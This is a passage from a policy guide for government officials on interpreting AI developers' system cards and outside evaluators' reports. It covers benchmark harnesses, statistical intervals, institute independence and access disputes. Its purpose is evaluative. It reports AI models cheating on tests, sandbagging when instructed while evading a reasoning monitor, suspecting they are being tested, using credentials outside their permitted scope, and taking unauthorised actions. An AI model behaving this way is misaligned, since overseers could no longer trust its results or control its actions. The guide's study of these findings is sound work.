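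OpenAI's biology scores look more precise than they are. For the High level, OpenAI compared Astra with experts on four tests. On one, Astra scored 63% against a threshold of 80%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI rightly used the higher figure because it was assessing danger, but an official who copied down the lower one would have wrongly concluded that Astra was below the threshold on that test.

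OpenAI based its thresholds for the Critical level in biology partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change them. It is also retiring two older tests. In one, some earlier versions of the model had inferred the number of correct answers from a label in the test's software.

Anthropic relied even more openly on judgement in assessing Opus 5.5. It treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The argument is reasonable, but a reader also needs the earlier Mythos 5.1 card to assess it.

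Anthropic also rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as "low". In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the alignment risk from another model, Fable 5, as "very low". The September card refers readers to an August risk report for the reasoning, so a ministry that cares about the difference would need to read that report too.

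An outsider could check some of the main claims in the two cards much more easily than others.

| Claim | What it rests on | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 has reached CB-1 but not CB-2 | Anthropic's tests, a comparison with Mythos 5.1, and a view of which weaknesses matter | Partly. Specialists could run similar tests if Anthropic gave them a version without safeguards, but the verdict would still depend on Anthropic's definitions |
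| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low" | The reasoning in Anthropic's August risk report | Not as a whole. Outsiders can criticise the reasoning and try some behaviour tests, but no single test produces the answer "low" |
| AI has not brought a sustained doubling in Anthropic's pace of development | Anthropic's internal measures, plus outside tests that it calls consistent with them | No, unless Anthropic opens its records |
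| Astra has reached the Critical cyber level | Benchmarks, OpenAI's laboratory attacks and Irregular's tests | Partly. Irregular did its own testing, but OpenAI has withheld the names of the products that Astra broke into, because they may still be vulnerable |
| Astra does seriously unwanted things about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated replays of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, scored by an AI monitor | No. The tasks are internal |
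| Astra scores 64.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, a test built around clinicians' needs | A public test, with an adjustment for the length of answers | Yes, by anyone with an account, some technical skill and money for the usage fees |

Even the last claim needs a little care, because Astra's score was 68.2 before the adjustment for length lowered it. Anyone repeating the test would have to make the same adjustment.

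### How the set-up moves a score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, found that people could solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two best scores for Astra on the same set of games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The gap comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. Under ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it saved. The other harness used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the material available to a model as it works. These features preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. With them, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting at "none", far above its best result under the standard harness. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

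Both scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and the other harness to see what a model can do with its maker's tools. OpenAI had already complained about the standard set-up in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). On one game, no model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's settings. The complaint is reasonable, since a customer who uses those settings will get the better performance.

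According to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article by the technology news site TNW, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though only the second score came from the standard harness. TNW admitted that it had made the same comparison. The fair comparison was 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

Which score an official should use depends on the decision. To judge what an attacker might manage, use the highest score that anyone has obtained, because attackers can choose their own tools. To judge a vendor's chatbot, use the result from the set-up most like the vendor's. (In this case neither score would help Marenda much, because puzzle games are a poor guide to advice about child allowances.)

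Even testers with good tools and plenty of time may not find everything a model can do. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound, since better prompts or longer runs might bring out more. It also instructed Astra to do badly on purpose and hide it. On one test of dangerous knowledge, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra covertly underperforming, though the test doesn't show that Astra does this without being told to.

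A related weakness of behaviour tests is that models increasingly suspect they are being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such suspicion in the written reasoning of about half of Astra's samples at the highest effort setting. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed it more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic said this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. A ministry should therefore put more weight on a card's evidence that a model can do something than on its evidence that the model won't do it.

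### What the outsiders did

The conditions outside testers worked under matter more than how many testers a system card lists. Apollo had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days, and on one of them it could not see the model's reasoning. Apollo found little misbehaviour, but it considered this weak evidence either way about Astra's alignment because the time was short and the model often suspected it was being tested. Britain's AI Security Institute also reported limited time and could not finish some of its tests.

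OpenAI hired four private organisations, which the card does not name, to look for jailbreaks. They found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, which is a much narrower finding than no jailbreaks at all. A jailbreak met the criteria only if it got the model to do things OpenAI's policies forbid while leaving it skilled enough to be useful. In its own searches, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and it then took steps to block them.

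Officials should look for a statement of whether the testers controlled what OpenAI published about their work. If there isn't one, they should treat the card's summary of that work as the developer's account and look for a report on the tester's own website. Astra's card does at least include findings unfavorable to OpenAI, such as malicious actions that the British institute saw in simulated cybersecurity tasks.

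### Comparing cards, and the missing languages

OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because it changes the tests, the scoring and its policies. For example, one test tempted models to attack a computer outside their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of cases according to the main part of Astra's card, and in 59.6% according to a later appendix, which used a slightly updated version of the test. OpenAI's launch page for Astra gives 48%, apparently for the same test. Astra's figure is zero in all three places, so the overall comparison between the two models holds. But an official who collected the three figures for Sol might mistake the differences for a trend.

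Comparisons between companies are weaker still. Anthropic's CB-2 and OpenAI's Critical level in biology both concern help with novel threats, and neither developer thinks its model has reached that level. Each used its own tests and its own criteria for reaching the level, so readers cannot tell from the two verdicts which model is safer. The OECD's guest authors noted the lack of a standard approach in 2024, and it remains a problem.

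Cards also differ in how much they disclose. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator thezvi called OpenAI's card for that earlier model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's much longer ones. This is one reader's opinion rather than a systematic comparison. Even a long card can leave out what a particular government needs.

Comparisons within one company's test are safer, because the developer can run all its models through the same scenarios. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Anthropic measured how often its models used credentials or files outside their permitted area. Help Net Security reports rates of 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5. These figures don't predict how often the models would do this in ordinary use, but a drop that large probably reflects a real change.

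For a state like Marenda, the most serious gap is the lack of results by language. OpenAI reports each health score as a single figure and divides its jailbreak results by topic rather than by language. Marenda's ministry therefore can't use these results, however good, to judge the model's health answers or refusals in Marendan.

### How far to rely on a card

There are good reasons to take system cards seriously. A large company that publishes false claims about a product risks lawsuits and trouble with regulators, and the EU's AI Office can demand information from developers. Anthropic and OpenAI also have reputations that would suffer if an outside tester exposed a false claim. Developers also have more access to their models than anyone else. OpenAI could test versions of Astra without the usual refusals, read the model's full reasoning and replay its own employees' work. One part of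 its automated search for jailbreaks used about 200,000 hours of computing on high-end AI chips, which no small ministry could match.

The legal argument is weaker for a small country, which would have trouble suing a foreign developer over a sentence in a system card. Its ministry can more simply put the sentences it relies on into the contract and have the vendor confirm that they apply to the product. If the vendor won't confirm a sentence, the ministry should stop relying on it.

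The main objection to relying on system cards is that developers evaluate their own models. They set the thresholds, can revise them, choose most of the tests and decide what goes into the public version. OpenAI's public account of Astra's safeguards, for instance, summarises a longer internal report that it keeps private partly to avoid helping attackers. Developers also use their own models as automated judges. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to assess how realistic its simulated coding sessions were. These practices can cause problems even when developers are honest, because people who have spent a year building a model may find the case for releasing it persuasive.

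Readers can reasonably trust a system card more when its developer admits something inconvenient. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's and that Astra searched for credentials more often. OpenAI gained nothing obvious by publishing either finding, so both are fairly credible. Claims of dangerous capability are a partial exception, because calling a model dangerously powerful also advertises it. Even so, a hospital is better off patching its servers early than waiting for proof of the danger.

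So Marenda can use Astra's card for its cyber warning whatever model its chatbot runs on. It could even have started on the warning before the card came out, because OpenAI announced on 7 August, nearly four weeks before the release, that it could not rule out Critical capability (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI has limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber features, which may give the hospitals some time. But the ministry can't know when attackers will get something similar without those limits, and its ageing software is a much easier target than the hardened systems in the tests.

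The staff can settle fewer questions about the chatbot from the system card for the model the vendor uses. They can learn what the model can broadly do in the tested languages, which weaknesses the developer already knows about, and what to ask the vendor. They should copy those points into the ministry's one-page record, along with the date of the card they read.

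## Reading reports from foreign institutes and independent evaluators

After reading a developer's system card, an official should look for a report by someone who doesn't sell the model. Government institutes and independent evaluators publish such reports on some of the most capable models. These reports are usually much shorter than system cards, so a small team can read one closely in an afternoon.

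### What evaluators publish, and when

METR, an American non-profit, publishes summaries of its tests on new models, reviews of developers' risk reports, and accounts of its attempts to get past developers' internal monitoring. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes both results for particular models and posts about longer-term trends.

Evaluators can publish a short summary as soon as a model comes out, as METR did for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, the same day as Anthropic's system card. Deeper work takes longer. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report came out on 20 October and 5 November. Results can also change without a new release. AISI published cyber results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April, and on 13 May it reported stronger results from a newer version of the same model, as Shah (2026) noted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities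 advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. A ministry that signs a contract in the week a model comes out should therefore search again about three months later.

Evaluators also hold some things back. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian industry ministry (ISED), Canada's institute advises evaluators to be as open as they can but to withhold dangerous test material, working methods for getting past safeguards, and a large share of the test questions, because developers might train later models on those questions. It says evaluators should still describe how they built and checked the material they withhold.

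The Canadian guidance distinguishes what evaluators can tell the public from what they can tell governments and other trusted bodies under suitable controls. A state relying on an institute's report can therefore reasonably ask for more than the institute has published. It should ask a narrow question, such as whether the testers tried a certain kind of system, so that the institute can answer without revealing its methods.

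### What the network has agreed, and what it hasn't

The international network wrote its guidance for evaluators, but readers can also use it as a checklist for judging reports. In addition to the points mentioned earlier, such as clear objectives and repeatable methods, the February 2026 list published by UK AISI includes estimating performance realistically, checking the work even when money is short, reporting each test separately and making sure that results apply outside the test. NIST called the consensus "preliminary".

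The July guidance is more useful for spotting weak work. For example, evaluators often adjust their prompts to get the best out of a model. If they do this on the same questions that produce the final score, the score will probably be too high. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and suggests setting aside 20–30% of the questions until the prompts are final.

Evaluators should also record which company's servers ran the model, because the same model can perform materially differently from one provider to another. A reader should be suspicious if an outside score is far below the developer's and the evaluator hasn't looked into why. NAAIMES also recommends that evaluators look for cheating and report any signs that the model may have detected that it was being tested.

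Members haven't settled whether every evaluation needs a risk model, an account of how what it measures could lead to real harm. They also haven't agreed how flexible report templates should be, which tests an evaluator with few resources should run first, or whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. Nobody can yet reliably measure a model's suspicion that it is being tested when its output shows no sign of it.

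### A checklist for outside reports

AEF-1, a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum issued in 2025, sets minimum conditions for a credible outside evaluation. Adan and colleagues summarise them as access, resources, freedom of analysis and openness about method. Evaluators need at least to be able to ask the model any question, and ideally they can examine its internal workings. They need enough computing power and time to explore and repeat tests. They also need control over what they test, how they test it and how they present the results.

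The checklist below turns these conditions into questions for a reader. The advice in the last column is this reference's own.

| Condition | What to look for | If it is missing or weak |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Which version the testers had, with which safeguards, and whether they could see its reasoning | Don't use the report as evidence that the model can't do something |
| Resources | How many attempts they made, with what computing budget, over how long | Treat the scores as a minimum |
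| Freedom of analysis | Who chose the tests and wrote the conclusions, and whether the developer could block or change anything | Give reassuring conclusions little more weight than the developer's own |
| Openness about method | What counted as success, how testers handled cheating, how uncertain the result is, and what they withheld | Use the general finding and ignore the exact number |

Much of this depends on the contract between the evaluator and the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that these contracts set terms for access, security, the evaluator's independence and legal protection for its work. It also warns that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's notes could undermine the assessment. A ministry will rarely see the contract, but it can ask the evaluator to summarise the terms.

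### Ten attempts at a simulated attack

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones and measured how far AI models could get in attacking it. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that an early version of the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no earlier model had finished it. The early version completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

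It is tempting to conclude that the model became twice as good within weeks. But ten attempts are very few, and a model that succeeds half the time in the long run could easily succeed three times in one set of ten and six in another. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of long-run success rates that fit the result reasonably well. One standard way to calculate it for small samples is the Wilson interval:

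centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 3 successes in 10, the centre is 0.356 and the half-width is 0.248, so the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, the centre is 0.572 and the half-width is 0.260, so the interval runs from about 31% to 83%.

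| Result | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| 30 of 100 (hypothetical) | 22–40% |
| 60 of 100 (hypothetical) | 50–69% |

The intervals for the two versions overlap between 31% and 60%, so the gap is only weak evidence that one version is better, though the overlap doesn't prove that they are equally good. A more direct calculation, Fisher's exact test, shows that if the versions were equally good, chance would split nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. With a hundred attempts each and the same success rates, the intervals would be clearly apart.

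The newer version was probably better, but the stronger evidence for this comes from a second simulated attack, called Cooling Tower. The newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished it before.

As the top row of the table shows, a model that "failed every time" in ten attempts could still have a true success rate of more than one in four.

These intervals account only for chance variation within one test. All ten attempts were on the same network, so the intervals don't measure how the model would do on a different one. AISI says its networks were easier than many real ones because they had no active defenders, they lacked common defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The tests also began with the attacker already inside the network.

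On the checklist, the British work does well on access because AISI tested the model before release and later received the newer version. AISI is also open about the method's limits. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at that limit, so the scores are a minimum estimate of the model's ability. Neither post states whether Anthropic could review the text. This omission matters less here because GPT-5.5, a competing company's model, also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

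A ministry can conclude that by spring 2026 some AI models could take over a small, poorly defended network by themselves once they had a way in, but not that an attack on its own network would succeed 30% or 60% of the time. It doesn't need to know which version was better, because either result is reason enough to fix an exposed system.

### Three estimates for one model

METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes how METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, then estimates the length of task the model would complete half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this length is the time a person would need, not how long the model runs.

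In June, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way, but the model cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, and on that rule the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40. When METR counted cheating as success, the estimate was over 270 hours. When it excluded the cheating attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, but this left no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most, and the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

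METR considers none of these figures robust, so an official shouldn't put any of them in a briefing as the model's time horizon. The middle figure shouldn't be chosen for looking moderate, because it has far less data behind it. The most useful finding is that METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software. A ministry thinking of using the model to write software should plan to check both that the code passes its tests and that it does what it's supposed to. METR thinks the wording of instructions can affect the cheating rate, so that figure also depends partly on the test.

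METR still assessed the danger, and judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. Since its own measurement had failed, it relied on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The judgement may well be right, but a regulator who quotes it should know that it rests partly on the developer's evidence.

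OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning, which is much more than most outsiders get. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post. METR reports that it changed no conclusions because of this review, and that both sides informally understood the review to be about confidential information. It admits that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. This candour makes the report easier to trust, though OpenAI could still have blocked those conclusions.

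METR was reassured that OpenAI had noticed and disclosed cases in which the model hid what it had done. If a later model showed far fewer such cases, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. An official who compares two reports by counting incidents could therefore wrongly conclude that the model with fewer incidents is safer.

### What carries over to another country

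*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues against automatically applying a finding about an AI system to another country, group of users or version of the system. This rule is right for chatbots and for any claim that a system is safe.

That standard is too strict for the claim that a dangerous capability exists, because one sound demonstration is enough to establish the claim for every country. A failed attempt to demonstrate the capability is much weaker evidence that it is absent.

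The expected harm from a cyberattack depends roughly on how likely someone is to try one, how likely the attempt is to succeed against local systems, and how much harm a successful attack would do. A foreign evaluation helps estimate only the second of these, and only in part. To estimate the rest, a government needs to know who might want to attack it, which models they can get, what software its hospitals run, and whether the wards could work on paper for a week.

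Marenda's ministry can now answer most of its cyber question. AISI's simulated networks were small and weakly defended, which sounds a good deal like the ministry's ageing payment system. The threat has therefore risen, at least from attackers who can get a capable model and find a way in. The staff don't know whether anyone is planning an attack, and no foreign institute can tell them. They could send the hospitals something like this:

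> British government testers found this year that some AI models, once inside a small, poorly protected computer network, can take it over without human help. Nobody has tested our systems this way, and we know of no planned attack. Please install all outstanding security updates this month, close old accounts, limit who can reach patient records, and record who logs in.

These steps follow AISI's own advice and also protect against human attackers, so the money won't be wasted if no AI attack comes. The evidence for an expensive monitoring system is weaker, because AISI's networks had no such defences and its results can't show how much they would help. Before buying one, the ministry should ask what it would detect on the hospitals' own machines.

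### When evaluators disagree or nobody has reported

Apparent disagreements often come from comparing different things. Some observers thought Mythos Preview was no better at cyber tasks than GPT-5.5, while Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put it about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI found that the assessments differed partly because there were two versions of Mythos Preview. Some test results came from the earlier version, while the partner organisations that Anthropic had chosen received the stronger April version.

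When two evaluators report different results, an official should check that they measured the same thing and tested the same version, with the same safeguards and a similar computing budget. The official should then check whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. A difference of one successful attempt, for example, should not change a decision. The Decoder reported from AISI's first results that GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, one fewer than AISI reported in May.

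If a real disagreement remains, a state should choose one result rather than average them. For a warning about attacks, it should use the more alarming result, provided that result comes from a sound test. METR's figure of 270 hours wouldn't qualify, because it counts tasks that the model didn't do properly. For a purchase, the state should use the less flattering result until the vendor can explain the difference. If the choice would change a major decision, the state should write to both evaluators, since they may already know why their results differ.

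Often there is no outside report, perhaps because nobody tested the model or because whoever did couldn't publish. The staff should search for reports under the model's earlier names and on its earlier versions, then ask the vendor and the developer whether an outsider has tested the model and on what terms.

For cyber planning, results from similar models can fill some of the gap. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, that length would grow nearly sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the trend. AISI warns that the trend isn't a forecast, and its estimates for long tasks depend on only six tasks. Still, it is safer to assume that a new leading model is at least as good at attacking networks as those AISI tested in the spring.

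The ministry can't assume from another model's good results that the chatbot gives parents sound advice about a fever. If the vendor can't produce an outside test of the chatbot's model, the staff should write "no outside evaluation found" in the ministry's record, with the date they looked.

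## Whether to trust a foreign evaluator

Marenda's warning to its hospitals depends largely on tests by one British institute. The minister who signs it might well ask why her country should trust people who work for another government. Critics' main objections to relying on foreign institutes are that they serve their own governments, depend on the companies they test, can stop providing evidence without warning, and decide what counts as harm.

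### Institutes serve their own governments

A government pays for its AI testing institute, sets its aims and can replace its head. Those aims include national security and sometimes help for national industry. The institute's staff will tend to choose tests, and perhaps interpret results, in ways that serve those aims. Another state that relies on the results has different interests, so on this argument it shouldn't treat the results as neutral.

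In February 2026, NIST promised that the American centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network and said the centre's work there should "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The centre's job also includes helping industry develop voluntary standards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, suggest that Britain's institute support national industry too, by helping British AI-testing firms win contracts, although they admit this would need a political decision to widen the institute's remit.

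There is much less evidence that such aims distort results. But an institute can protect its country's companies without changing any score, by testing their foreign rivals more often. An official should therefore look at what an institute chooses to test as well as what it finds.

The best reply to this objection is that a biased evaluator can still be informative, as long as one knows which way the bias runs. Suppose an institute is reluctant to criticise its own country's products. When a product is safe, the institute reports "safe" 95% of the time, and when a product is unsafe, it still reports "safe" 60% of the time. (These figures are invented.) A ministry that starts out thinking the two equally likely can calculate how much to believe each report:

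chance the product is safe after a "safe" report = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60) = 61%

chance it is unsafe after an "unsafe" report = 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.05) = 89%

The favourable report barely changes the ministry's initial estimate of 50%. The unfavourable report is almost as informative as one from a neutral evaluator that is right 90% of the time.

It can be hard to tell which way a bias runs, though. An institute that warns about dangerous AI may annoy its country's AI companies, but the warnings also help justify its own budget. Britain's latest budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It is therefore unclear whether alarming findings are against the British institute's interest.

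A ministry can also compare capability findings from several evaluators, because one country's bias shouldn't appear in another country's results. It should check how separate the evaluators are. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software. A fault in Inspect could give them all the same wrong result.

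### Institutes need developers' goodwill

The British institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It tests the models companies volunteer, and a company that dislikes a report can refuse access next time. Without access, the institute can do little of its main work, so its managers have a reason to soften criticism. The American centre is in a similar position. It reviews models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*.

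People also move between governments and AI companies. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who set up the British institute, later became an adviser to Anthropic. Official advice on the appointment, published by the UK government, noted that he had made numerous decisions affecting the AI industry. Onwurah, who chairs a parliamentary committee, has also asked questions about Matt Clifford, who took a senior role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a government research agency. Neither case shows that anyone changed a test result, but officials should know about such links before they rely on an institute's opinion of the company involved.

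Legal powers like those of the EU's AI Office might help less than expected. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, sees them as the step missing from Britain's response to Mythos. But the law firm CMS, in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, says it is unclear whether EU law covers a model that its developer keeps off the EU market. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September 2026, after months of talks. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which the agency did not have.

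The best evidence against this objection is the British institute's record. An article from CEPA, a transatlantic-relations think tank, reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, for example, the institute found more than a dozen flaws that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them. (The article's writer held a fellowship from Google, whose models the institute also tests, though it isn't obvious which way that would bias her.) In August 2026 the institute's testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In November the institute wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace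 human control, calls for global action* reported.

However, a state can't tell from published criticism what an institute left out. Institutes need developers' goodwill, which pushes them towards reassuring findings, so a state that relies on an institute can take its criticism of a developer more or less at face value but should discount its praise. The state should not treat the institute's silence as evidence in the developer's favour.

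### Access can stop without warning

A relying state usually has no agreement with the developer or the institute. The developer can end the institute's access, the developer's government can tell it to do so, and the institute can stop publishing. None of them has to consult the relying state, which could lose its evidence just as a more dangerous model appears.

In 2026 the British institute nearly lost its access to American models. In April it was the only non-American body with access to judge the safety of Claude Mythos Preview, according to CEPA. On 12 June the US government barred non-US nationals from two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered even cyber defenders working for international partners, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Four days later a British minister told the House of Lords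 that the institute had seen both models before their release, according to a transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The controls ended on 30 June, but only a set of US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and withheld it from testers outside the United States. Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The UK AI Security Institute wrote in a letter that no organisation outside the US had access. Anthropic did not explain the decision, though it said it was working with the US government to widen access. The institute had not lost access to every model. Its director told a parliamentary committee that his staff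 had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had reviewed them. Politico cited two anonymous sources, a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official, also anonymous, confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

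Some coverage claimed more than this evidence supports. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described the news as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Both companies had released models on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5, but a reported request doesn't establish that Anthropic withheld that model from the institute. British ministers also never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

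On 11 October the Telegraph, a British newspaper, reported that the White House had reversed its request. The companies and President Trump's representatives did not immediately respond to questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed on the record that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so his statement didn't show what the institute had received from OpenAI and Anthropic.

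Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The institute had been without Mythos 5.1 since 1 September.

Britain had unusual advantages in this dispute. Its institute is the best-funded government body of its kind, and Britain shares intelligence with the United States and three other English-speaking countries through the Five Eyes group. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told CEPA that its partnership with the US government was "very robust". Even so, Narayan said Britain had spent weeks working with the US government and developers "to retain access", according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. The Indian Express reported that he also told journalists that anyone reliant on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Marenda, which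 relies on Britain's reports, would have had no part in those talks.

A foreign evaluator may also keep some of its results secret. The United States has run a classified benchmarking process since June, according to CEPA, so a state that relies on American evaluations may never see some of the results.

Even if an institute loses access to new models, the tests it has already done remain useful. The British institute's spring results would still have supported Marenda's hospital warning if the institute had never regained access. A state that refuses all foreign evaluations because access might be cut off gives up that evidence immediately, and for most models it has only the developer's claims.

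Outsiders can do some useful work even without testing a model. CAISS, a Norwegian group, reviewed Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 while the US ban was in force. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the group compared the card with earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, looking at how transparent the claims were and how far outsiders could verify them. It did not test the models. Other states could do the same kind of review without anyone's permission.

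The objection is therefore a good reason not to depend on one institute. A ministry should write down now which other sources it would use if that institute's reports stopped. It can also favour open-weight models where they are good enough, because no government can recall a model that people have downloaded.

### Whoever writes the test decides what counts as harm

Every safety test needs a rule for what counts as a failure, and the people who write the rule choose the harms that worry them. Officials in other countries who use the results will tend to discuss the harms that were measured and neglect the rest. Over a few years, a foreign institute may shape their country's policy without anyone there agreeing to it.

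The British institute's list of subjects gives some support to this argument. *AI Security Institute* (Lloyd, 2025), a government answer to Parliament on whether the institute would gain regulatory powers, lists the institute's concerns as cyber risks, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. These are sensible priorities for Britain, but none of them covers a chatbot's mistake that causes a family to miss a child allowance.

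The institute also answers to politicians in its own country. When the government renamed it in 2025, Kyle, then technology secretary, promised to keep both Houses of Parliament informed about its work. Nobody made such a promise to Marenda's parliament. Even British MPs can have trouble getting a meeting. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that his committee had waited almost two months for the institute to respond to its request.

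Rich allies worry about sovereignty too. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argues that officials in Washington could see a British-led network that needs early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Preston Byrne, a lawyer, has suggested that Britain would get earlier access if it regulated online speech less. If Britain and the United States disagree about which speech is harmful, a test of harmful speech from either country will reflect that country's view.

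Britain may soon have more influence over these definitions. The prime minister announced on 30 November that the institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion by the G20, a group of large economies. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Most small states have no seat of their own at the G20, so those that want their concerns reflected in the standards should send comments before the members agree on a text.

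A state that relies on foreign evaluations still makes its own decisions and remains accountable for them, as WHO's guidance requires of medicines regulators. This is the usual reply to concerns about trusting a foreign evaluator, and it is true of any single decision. But a ministry cannot weigh evidence that doesn't exist, so the reply doesn't address harms that nobody has measured.

Refusing foreign tests wouldn't give Marenda control over how harm is defined, because it would then be relying on the developer's definitions, which are also foreign. Marenda gains control by adding tests for the harms it cares about. Who defines harm matters a great deal for the benefits chatbot but hardly at all for the cyber warning, because anyone would count a hospital losing its records as a harm.

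### Chinese evaluators as an alternative

A government that distrusts American and British testers could look to China, which CEPA lists among the countries that have set up their own institutes. Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, has state backing and both builds and tests AI models. The same four objections apply to such a tester.

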